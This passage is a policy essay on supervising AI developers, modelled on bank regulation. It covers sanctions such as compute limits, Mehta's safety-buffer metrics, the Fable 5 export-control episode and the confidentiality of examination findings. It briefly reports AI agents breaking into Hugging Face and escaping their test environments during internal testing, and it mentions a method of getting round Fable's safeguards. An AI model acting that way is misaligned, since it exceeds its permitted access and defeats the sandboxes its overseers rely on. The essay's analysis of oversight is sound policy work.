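The closest precedent for a sanction that does not use capital is the Federal Reserve's 2018 limit on Wells Fargo's growth. Staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, largely to meet sales targets. The Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and risk management. ICBA's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) notes that the bank also had to replace three directors.

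The limit lasted until June 2025. The Federal Reserve (2025) said it removed the limit after reviewing the bank's repairs and the required outside assessments, and after making its own assessment of governance. It kept the other parts of the 2018 order in force. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025), credited the bank's managers, its board and strict supervision, and said all three would have to continue.

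The bank's shares surged when the limit ended, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025), so investors evidently thought the limit was costly. Bloomberg also calls the punishment unprecedented, which means it was not a routine tool for examiners. Nor was it graduated, since the bank faced the same limit after six years of repairs as on the first day. The limit lasted seven years, which may show that a very large company takes that long to change, or that its managers could live with the limit for longer than the Federal Reserve expected.

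A supervisor could limit an AI developer's computing power instead of its assets, but not for seven years. Over roughly the same period, JPMorgan Chase's assets grew by 60%, from about $2.5 trillion to about $4 trillion. If a developer's training compute stayed fixed while its rivals doubled theirs every six months (an assumed rate), the rivals would be using 60% more than the developer after about four months and four times as much after a year.

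### Scoring the substitutes

The table compares possible substitutes with a capital add-on. Each substitute gets one point for each of the add-on's useful properties it has, and half a point for each marked "partly". The scoring assumes a statute that lets the supervisor act on an unsafe practice without showing that the developer broke a specific rule.

| Sanction | Graduated | No breach needed | Cost continues | Ends with repair | Score |
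|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital add-on (banks only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Limit on training compute or internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Bond held by the supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Licence conditions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 3½ |
| Required outside assessors | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 3½ |
| Delayed release | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | 3 |
| Mandatory insurance | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | 3 |
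| Loss of liability protection or public contracts | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | 3 |
| Fines | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Removal of executives | No | No | No | No | 0 |

A bond is the closest financial equivalent to a capital add-on. The developer would deposit money with the supervisor and get it back after repairing the fault. If a start-up's investors expect a return of 20% a year and the deposit earns 4%, a $1 billion bond would cost the company $160 million a year. The same bond would cost a richer company only $60 million a year if the gap between those two rates were 6 points, so the supervisor would have to set the amount company by company. The bond would not make a model safer while the company delayed the repair.

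A limit on compute would restrain the risky activity itself. After an orange finding, for example, the supervisor could cap a developer's next training run at twice the compute of its largest so far. After a red finding, it could allow no increase. But a developer could evade the limit in the ways Ball and Ramakrishnan describe for compute thresholds.

Limits on internal use would avoid part of this problem. A supervisor could restrict how many AI agents a developer ran on its own research, which tools they could use or whether they could reach the internet. It could also check the logs. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a limit of this kind would have applied where the danger arose. Such limits would also leave the developer free to sell its existing models.

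Delaying a release is a less precise sanction. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, a delay of about two days would cost the company as much as Commonwealth Bank's add-on cost the bank in a year (ignoring the difference in currency), though the company might recover some of the revenue later. A delay works best when a specific warning has gone unanswered, because the team can use the time to run the missing test. It is less useful for correcting a bad habit, since two weeks is too short to show that people have begun to object more freely. It also has no effect on a model that the company uses only internally.

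Licence conditions could include any of these limits, or a narrower requirement, such as a written answer to every safety objection before release. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a framework, modelled on the licensing of national banks, that would have executives certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. An executive who had to sign would have a reason to ask what researchers were worried about, though he might consult lawyers first. Companies would need a new charter every ten years, which is much too long to wait before responding to a culture finding. A supervisor that could only revoke the charter would probably hesitate to do so for anything short of a disaster.

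Both banks had to accept outside assessors. Assessors would cost a developer relatively little, and they would make the other sanctions easier to end fairly, because somebody has to confirm that the company has fixed the fault. An assessor who reported every three months would also let the supervisor relax a limit in stages, as APRA did when it halved the add-on.

Mandatory insurance has a precedent in nuclear power, where American law has required operators to carry it since 1957. An insurer could in principle charge a careless developer more, but insurers have almost no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and premiums might rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the developer's culture. Cover of a few billion dollars would also be small compared with the worst harms.

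The government could also withdraw a benefit, such as liability protection or public contracts. The liability protection that Ball proposes does not yet exist at the federal level, and losing it would hurt only a company that expected lawsuits. A department that relied on a developer's models might resist cancelling its contracts, and a developer that sold little to the government would lose little if they were cancelled.

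Removing executives is the sanction least like a capital add-on, because a supervisor can't apply it in small amounts or easily reverse it. American bank regulators must generally prove serious personal misconduct before they remove a banker, but culture findings usually describe a group. New leaders may also inherit the same habits. The power would still be useful against an executive who obstructed examiners or kept refusing to act.

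Some legislators want much harsher personal penalties. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill that would require permits for advanced AI work and bar some employees from the industry for ten years. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026) adds that decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and that their companies could lose their authorisation to operate. Penalties this severe might deter deliberate defiance, but they would also give employees a strong reason to consult a lawyer before telling an examiner about a missed warning.

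Among these options, a limit on compute or internal use would be the best substitute for a capital add-on, and outside assessors would judge when to lift it. A bond would be a reasonable first step for a fault that didn't yet justify slowing the company's work.

### What a fine is worth

Fines are the main penalty in existing frontier AI laws, but the maximums differ widely. The EU's AI Act allows a fine of up to 3% of a general-purpose model provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, or 0.0025% of that turnover.

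| | European ceiling | California's ceiling for one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fine | $1.2 billion | $1 million |
| Share of turnover | 3% | 0.0025% |
| Time the developer takes to earn it | About 11 days | About 13 minutes |
| Expected cost if the chance of the full fine is one in ten | $120 million | $100,000 |

California would need to prove 1,200 separate violations to match the European maximum. Even the European fine might not deter a company that expected to escape it. If releasing a model two weeks early were worth $500 million, the fine would outweigh the gain only if the chance of receiving it in full exceeded about 42%.

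From a culture supervisor's point of view, the laws also fine companies for the wrong things. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company can publish every document on time even if its researchers don't voice their doubts.

Once a company has paid an ordinary fine, it has no further financial reason to fix the fault. A legislature could instead let the supervisor charge a daily penalty until a developer obeyed an order. At $200,000 a day, the penalty would come to $73 million a year, roughly the size of Commonwealth Bank's add-on. But the supervisor would first have to issue an order specific enough for a court to tell whether the developer had obeyed it.

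### Mehta's safety buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Pranav Mehta's proposal for an early-warning system, replaces capital with restrictions on how a developer uses a model internally. A riskier or less thoroughly tested model would need a larger "buffer", meaning more safety testing, time and independent audits. Officials would turn the buffer requirement into controls such as isolating the model from a network or limiting its access to tools.

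Mehta defines three measures. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It is the product of the model's effective training compute, its autonomy and its reach, which is the share of users and systems it could affect. Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1. Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) adds up the hours experts have spent trying to make the model fail, with each expert's hours weighted for independence and access. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), also from 0 to 1, is higher if the model keeps behaving safely under adversarial prompts and on long tasks.

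Mehta uses the example of an invented research agent, Model X, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. His best estimates are 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the range of possible values is wide because the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do. Officials would use the upper ends, 0.85 and 0.25, which more than double the ECAR.

| Measure | Model X | Illustrative level for the strictest tier |
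|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ or more puts a model in this tier |
| CRTH | 588 weighted hours | At least 1,000 needed |
| ARS | 0.62 | At least 0.75 needed |

The 588 hours come from 1,680 hours of actual work. The developer's own testers worked 1,200 of those, which count as only 360 because the testers are not independent. To reach 1,000, the developer could add 1,373 hours from the same internal team or 412 hours from fully independent experts with complete access, which gives it a strong incentive to admit outsiders.

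Because Model X does badly on all three measures, the developer could not give it more users or tools. The model would also lose the ability to change production software until an independent audit. More testing and better scores could later move it to a less restrictive tier. These controls have all the useful properties of a capital add-on, and the developer spends much of the money on testing.

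Officials would also tighten the buffers when the whole sector advanced unusually quickly, just as bank regulators can demand more capital during a credit boom. Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index as the trigger, based mainly on how quickly the total ECAR of the most important developers is rising. Officials would not have to follow the index automatically, but they would have to explain their decision publicly.

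Mehta's ECAR formula measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the sector. If a rival built a more autonomous agent, Model X's autonomy score would fall, even though Model X had not become safer. Mehta considers relative scoring appropriate for monitoring the whole sector, but it is a poor way to decide when to relax the controls on one developer.

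None of the measures covers culture either. A developer could buy enough testing to satisfy the formula while its managers kept ignoring what the testers found. A supervisor could address this by raising the required levels after a poor examination, much like APRA's add-on. For example, a red finding might increase the minimum from 1,000 weighted hours to 1,300 until the company's behaviour improved.

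Mehta presents the scheme as a voluntary pilot with thresholds that still need testing. He acknowledges that developers would try to manipulate the measures, as banks have manipulated risk estimates, and that officials cannot audit "AI capital" as they audit a balance sheet. A precise score might make a model look safer than anyone knows it to be. He also warns that the government might misuse its power over developers. He suggests that American developers could send their reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. The department used those controls against Anthropic this year.

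### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality at scale, so it shut both models down for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

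The government had apparently learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details, and says the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without seeing that evaluation.

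The controls ended on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

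The order resembled a capital add-on in that the government did not have to prove a breach and Anthropic kept losing business while the order lasted. But it was hardly graduated. About a week before it ended, officials allowed a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use Mythos 5, while everyone else still had no access. The order also set no public test that Anthropic could meet to end it, so the company had to negotiate. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the eventual conditions as "the price of getting back online".

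Its legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce restricted all foreigners under a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries. The essay also questions whether someone who prompts a model and gets an answer has received an export, since the user never gets the model itself. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. His main objection, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), is that no coherent legal standard governs when the government should use such a power.

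Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to. Ten days before the order, the White House had set up a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises officials for then choosing the "least answerable instrument". Kessler later told the committee that companies now knew his bureau could limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the voluntary process. That threat may well make developers cooperate, but it also makes the process much less voluntary.

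### The cost to safety work

The Fable order also shows that a sanction can obstruct the people trying to fix the problem. Any foreign national on Anthropic's safety staff lost access to the model whose safeguards worried the government.

A limit on compute could have a similar effect. A company with less computing power might protect its next product and cut its safety research. The supervisor could exempt safety work, but developers would then have a reason to label other projects as safety work, and the difference is sometimes unclear. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. A cap on the size of any single training run would be simpler, because it would leave the rest of the company's computers free for testing and monitoring. The supervisor could also forbid a developer to reduce its safety staff or their share of compute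 while the limit lasted.

Employees may also become less candid if what they tell an examiner could lead to a sanction. Karnofsky described a similar pressure on the people who assessed Anthropic's models. Smaller, gradual sanctions would reduce that pressure, since no single interview could stop a release. Supervisors could reduce it further by imposing lighter sanctions on a company whose staff had reported the problem and whose managers had begun to fix it.

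### Rivals outside the system

Wells Fargo's main competitors were banks that answered to the same regulators. An AI developer under a compute limit might lose customers and researchers to foreign companies that its supervisor could not examine. If those customers moved to a less careful developer, the public might be no safer. CEPA (2026) argues that the Fable order hurt the people who defend computer systems, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground.

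Thomas would partly close this gap by stopping cloud companies from offering a foreign model in the United States unless his industry body had certified that version. He expects the rule to work better on businesses than on individuals, because a determined user could get around it. It would not protect American developers' sales abroad.

This is a good reason to start with mild sanctions and to prefer limits on internal use to delayed releases. A developer that loses $60 million a year on a bond can still compete, and one that has to run fewer research agents can keep serving its customers. The objection is weaker when the danger comes from the company itself, because a foreign rival's progress does not make it safe to run more agents if they are breaking out of their test environments.

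### A judge's part

Commonwealth Bank agreed to its add-on and Wells Fargo to its limit, so neither case shows whether such a sanction would survive a court challenge. An AI developer might refuse to agree. Under a statute like the export-control law, which exempts most decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, it would have few ways to challenge the sanction. Another company sued over the Fable order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

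Anthropic wants courts to have much more control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill under which the government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, and the harm would have to exceed roughly the same thresholds as in California's SB 53.

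A procedure like this would have forced Commerce to defend its evidence about Fable, but few culture findings could meet that test. Anthropic also has an interest in making its models hard to stop. The draft is one of several proposals, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes it uncertain which, if any, will pass.

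Legislators could instead give judges a larger role in more severe sanctions. The supervisor could require an outside assessor or a modest bond immediately, and the developer could appeal afterwards. Except in emergencies, the supervisor would have to give written reasons, name the conditions for lifting the limit and hold a prompt hearing before limiting compute or internal use. An order delaying a release would need the fastest review, because a developer gains little from winning its case after rivals have overtaken it.

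A delay could therefore expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to defend the Fable order in court by 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls.

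## Confidential findings or public reports

A court hearing on a delayed release would make some of the supervisor's evidence public. Most bank examinations never reach a court, and outsiders seldom learn what the examiners found. Legislators who wanted examinations of AI developers would have to decide how much of this secrecy to copy.

### What the bank rule covers

Confidential supervisory information includes examination reports, ratings, letters between a bank and its supervisor, and the supervisor's internal memos. Freedom of information law lets American agencies withhold it. The OCC treats this information as its own property, even when the bank holds a copy. A bank may show it to directors, employees, lawyers, auditors and some consultants who need it for their work, but generally needs the OCC's permission to show it to anyone else. The FDIC has a similar rule, according to Orrick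 (2026).

The OCC's current rule also suggests that people who disclose this material without permission could face a fine or prison. In August the OCC (2026) proposed removing that warning, partly because it discouraged banks from asking for permission. The proposal would also let banks share findings without asking in six situations. For example, a bank could show them to a candidate for chief risk officer if the board approved and no other candidate for the job was seeing them. It could also show them to up to three potential merger partners. On 19 October, Meyerson and Allexon (2026) still described this as a proposal in *OCC Plan May Bring Data Sharing Flexibility, Diligence Issues*.

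An AI law would need an exception like the one for job candidates, because a candidate for head of safety at a developer ought to know whether examiners think the company ignores its safety staff.

The OCC's proposal also separates a firm's own records from the supervisor's copies. If a bank writes a business plan for its own purposes, only the copy it sends to examiners is confidential supervisory information. Without this distinction, a developer could send its supervisor an embarrassing test result and claim that the law forbade it to discuss the result with anyone else. An AI law should also leave employees free to describe their own experience. The researcher who withdrew her memo should not risk prison for telling a friend why she withdrew it, whether or not she also told an examiner.

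Banks are not allowed to publish their ratings, even good ones. If they could, customers would soon assume that any bank that said nothing had a bad rating. With only five developers, people would draw that conclusion almost immediately, because once four had published good findings, everybody could guess what the fifth's were. So if legislators let each company choose whether to publish, they could not expect bad findings to stay secret.

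### Runs, candour and secrets

The OCC warns that uncontrolled disclosure could drive away a bank's customers and investors and might cause a run. A run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived, because depositors who expect others to withdraw have a reason to withdraw first. Depositors would also be right to take a bad rating seriously, since confidential ratings contain predictive information that public financial figures lack, according to Columbia SIPA.

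AI developers have no depositors, and their shareholders can sell their shares but usually can't demand their money back from the company. Suppose a developer has $30 billion in cash and spends $2 billion a month more than it earns. If a damaging report ended all new investment, the company would have 15 months to fix the fault and win investors back, whereas Silicon Valley Bank had two days. A developer that had borrowed heavily to build data centres would have less time, since its lenders might refuse to renew their loans. But with a few weeks' warning before publication, it could explain its plans to the lenders.

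Secrecy may even harm investors when a developer is preparing to list on the stock market. Buyers of its shares would want to know that a supervisor might soon limit its training runs. If that were kept confidential by law, they would pay too much, and insiders who knew could profit. A bank cannot quote its rating in a prospectus, but it must still disclose the underlying problems if they would matter to investors. An AI statute could require a developer to publish any serious unresolved finding before it sold shares to the public.

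Candour matters as much at a developer as at a bank. The OCC argues that publicity would make banks less willing to share information and make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that having evaluators inside AI companies might lead employees to censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators cannot see.

Managers would probably tell an examiner less if they expected their answers to be published, but researchers might say more. The two OpenAI employees whose warnings about monitoring apparently changed nothing would have little reason to talk to an examiner who could only send another private report to the same executives. They might prefer an examiner whose conclusions the company could not suppress, as long as nobody could trace those conclusions to them.

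The argument for confidentiality is stronger for AI developers than for banks. Disclosing a bank's bad loans would embarrass it and help its rivals for a while, but disclosing a working method of defeating a model's safeguards could help a terrorist. Confidential findings can also be stolen from a supervisor's files. American Banker's *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* reports at least two major breaches at federal financial agencies early in President Trump's second term. One was probably the intrusion at the OCC, which ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) says gave outsiders access to highly sensitive information.

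In July the three federal bank regulators responded with a joint policy, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026). Examiners may now read the most sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to their agency's computers. The bank identifies what it considers highly sensitive, and the regulators decide whether to take extra precautions. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) gives network diagrams and detailed security test results as examples of such material. These precautions protect the evidence behind a conclusion, so a supervisor could follow all of them and still publish the conclusion itself, for example that managers had ignored a security warning for six months.

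### Why the public has a claim

Most bank customers can accept confidential examinations because the government insures their deposits, but nobody insures the public against a dangerous AI model. People who never use the model cannot protect themselves by choosing a more careful developer. They can press legislators or regulators to act, but only if they know there is a problem.

Secrecy also protects the supervisor from scrutiny. Tarullo writes that agency leaders are less accountable to Congress and the public because outsiders find supervision so hard to monitor. He cites a report that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%. The planned cut was public, but outsiders cannot tell which problems the remaining examiners have stopped pursuing.

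The best evidence of what people can learn from disclosure comes from the files that the Federal Reserve released in April 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The Fed normally keeps such documents secret to encourage candour, but it made an exception because the failure had threatened other banks. Outsiders could have learned about the bank's bond losses from its accounts, but not how long examiners had delayed their agreement with the bank. Once the files were public, the examiners' critics and defenders could use the same documents to argue about what had caused the delay.

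Congress has made some disclosure about bank supervision mandatory. If a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the inspector general of the bank's federal regulator must review how the regulator supervised it. The law makes most of that review available to the public. An AI law could require a similar review after any serious incident, such as the Hugging Face break-in, instead of only after a company fails.

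If the public sees files only from failed banks, readers learn which warnings examiners ignored before a disaster, but not how often examiners ignored similar warnings and nothing happened. An AI supervisor should therefore also release a few ordinary examinations, chosen at random.

### What developers must publish now

AI legislation has so far relied much more on public disclosure than banking law does. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to issue a report with each new frontier model. In the report, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

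Developers may redact these documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether a company had redacted something merely because it was embarrassing.

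SB 53 is more protective of what developers tell the state. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the state's emergency services office must publish an annual report of combined, anonymous information on safety incidents.

The EU's Code of Practice gives the regulator more information than it gives the public. Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a detailed report on each model, which they may redact only if national security law requires it. They have to publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office can compare a summary with the full document and notice if it is misleading, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules limit what the office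 can say about the difference.

In both systems, the developer writes the public account. Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators write it instead, in a detailed report at least every three months. Each report would describe what the evaluators examined, what they found, the evidence for it, how certain they were, and which earlier recommendations the developer had not carried out. The developer would see a draft and have a limited time to point out factual errors.

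The company would also have a narrow right to redact sensitive material. Charnock and colleagues point to terms proposed by Dario Amodei that would let a company remove security details, legally privileged material, commercial secrets and other people's confidential information, but not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

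Existing practice gives companies more control than this. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the July break-in, apart from an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. In its earlier report on four developers, METR says it left out some context without marking every omission, so readers can't judge how much the unmarked omissions matter.

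Quarterly reports would suit technical findings, because models and safeguards change quickly, but they would be too frequent for culture findings because they could reveal who raised a concern. Suppose a developer's staff make 28 formal objections in a year, or about seven a quarter. A quarterly report that described an objection to a cyberattack test would point to one or two people. An annual report could describe a pattern across all 28 objections.

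### What needs secrecy

An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), sorts information by who should receive it. Only governments would learn about a developer's training methods and upcoming training runs. Information about risks, accidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed information themselves. Some information is hard to sort. A new method of controlling a model's behaviour, for instance, is a safety measure that competitors might also want to copy for commercial reasons.

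Under this scheme, developers would share descriptions of their internal procedures, including procedures that failed or that nobody adopted. This could help a rival avoid the same mistakes. But if a description came from a culture examination, the rival might learn which researchers were unhappy and offer them jobs. Culture findings therefore need to be handled separately.

Only the details of model test results need to be secret. A supervisor can report that a model gave useful help with a cyberattack, and how testers established this, without publishing the instructions that produced the help. Software security has a workable custom for releasing such details later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, generally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Some results in biology should stay secret much longer, because fixing one company's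 model would not make the information harmless.

The case for confidentiality is weakest for compliance failures. When a developer promises to run a test and doesn't, the public has relied on a false assurance. The supervisor should name the company and the broken promise after giving the company a chance to reply. Banking law already requires regulators to publish final enforcement orders, although they may delay publication for a reasonable time if it would seriously threaten a bank's safety.

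Findings about how a named team behaves have the strongest claim to confidentiality. If a public report said that the cyber-testing team stopped objecting after it got a new manager in March, everyone at the company would know who the manager was. If the team had nine members and the examiners had interviewed six, the manager would have six people to suspect. If only one of those six had withdrawn a memo, the manager would know whom to blame.

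Keeping findings about a team confidential also protects a manager who discouraged objections, and he could move to another developer and do the same there. The supervisor should therefore report the findings to the company's board and check what the board does. If the supervisor later takes formal action against the manager, it should publish the order with his name. It should not name him publicly before then, because he would not have had a fair opportunity to contest the accusation.

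A finding about the whole company falls between these cases. The Australian regulator published its 2018 report on Commonwealth Bank's culture without identifying the employees who had spoken to it. It then asked the boards of 36 other financial companies to assess themselves against the report, which it could not have done if the report had been secret. But Commonwealth Bank had tens of thousands of employees, so the critics among them were much harder to identify than they would be at an AI developer.

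### Mixed arrangements

Supervisors do not have to choose one rule for everything. The table sets out a possible mixture.

| Finding | What the public sees | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Model test result | The conclusion and method, promptly | Attack details until the company repairs the flaw; dangerous biology for longer |
| Compliance failure | The company, the broken rule and any sanction, once the decision is final | Trade secrets in the evidence |
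| Pattern across a company | The pattern and the company's response, after about a year | Interview notes, quotations and team names |
| Behaviour of a named team | Nothing, unless it leads to a formal order | The finding, which goes to the board |
| Supervisor's own performance | The number and age of unresolved findings, every year | Details that identify a company |

American law has a precedent for splitting a report this way. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, regulators assess whether banks meet the credit needs of their communities, including poorer neighbourhoods. Each assessment has a public section with the rating and the reasons for it. A confidential section contains anything that identifies a customer, an employee or a person who gave information in confidence, along with statements the regulator considers too sensitive or speculative to release. A culture report could be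 divided the same way, with the company's overall pattern in the public section.

Two organisations assess nuclear plants in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its inspection reports but withholds sensitive security details. Some reports discuss whether workers at a named plant feel free to raise safety concerns. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, keeps its evaluations confidential so that operators will speak frankly to their peers. An AI supervisor and an industry body like the one Thomas proposes could divide their work similarly. But the industry body should have to tell the supervisor about serious dangers. Otherwise, companies might disclose them only to the industry body, which could not act on them.

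Delayed release would suit findings about a whole company. The OCC's proposal would generally open its files to freedom of information requests after 25 years. The OCC argues that by then most of the people involved will have left, its criticisms will no longer apply, and competitors will gain little from reading them. The FDIC has also proposed a 25-year rule, which would let banks release old material themselves.

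Those conditions could be met much sooner at an AI developer. OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI lasted less than a year, so a criticism of how it worked would have been out of date long before 2048. The supervisor could publish company-wide findings after one year and fuller examination reports after three, with trade secrets removed. Interview notes should remain secret for decades, because a researcher may spend her whole career at the same few companies and need the goodwill of people she once criticised.

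A supervisor could give the public some information sooner by publishing themes it finds across developers. For example, it could report that developers often lose warnings when a project moves between teams, and describe a remedy that worked. Such a report would help developers more than the public because it could include little about any one company.

Published sanctions give more detail, but they cover only faults serious enough to reach that stage. A supervisor that wanted to avoid controversy could deal with everything informally and publish nothing. Someone outside the agency therefore needs to see the files. The Government Accountability Office is already allowed to read the bank regulators' examination records, but it generally may not publicly identify a bank that is still open. An inspector general for AI supervision could work under the same limit and report how many serious findings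 were more than a year old and how often agency leaders had overruled examiners.

Legislators should also be able to read findings about individual companies in private, since they gave the supervisor its powers. Because they might leak the findings for political advantage, access should be limited to a small committee and exclude the interview notes. This access would be most useful when the public figures looked worrying. If an annual report showed twelve serious findings, nine of them more than a year old, the committee could ask which companies were involved and why the supervisor had waited.

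### Testing whether people stop talking

Nobody appears to have measured whether employees of AI developers become less candid when outsiders publish their findings. Examiners could test this by checking whether employees mention events the examiners already know about. Counting the concerns employees raise would not settle the question.

Suppose examiners know from the logs that staff interrupted a training run in May after an agent behaved strangely. They would interview people who had worked on the run and ask what had surprised them that month, without mentioning the interruption. Beforehand, they would tell a randomly chosen half of the teams that a public report would draw on their interviews after a year, and tell the other half that the findings would go only to the board and the supervisor. They would have to keep both promises. If the prospect of publication made people cautious,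 fewer people in the teams told about the public report would mention the interruption.

This would take a manageable number of interviews. If 60% of people mentioned a known event when they expected the findings to stay confidential, and 45% did when they expected publication, examiners would need about 173 interviews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 35 per group at each of five developers. These rates are invented, and examiners would need more interviews in practice because members of the same team tend to answer alike and different teams would compare what the examiners had told them.

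An anonymous survey could reveal things the interviews would miss, such as whether employees had moved a conversation to a private channel because an evaluator might read it, or had told a colleague about a problem but not the examiner.

If candour fell sharply, the supervisor should wait longer before publishing or publish less about each company. If candour stayed the same, the supervisor could publish sooner. But it should repeat the test after a published finding has caused a developer to delay a release or lose a large investor, because only then would employees know how much their answers could harm the company.
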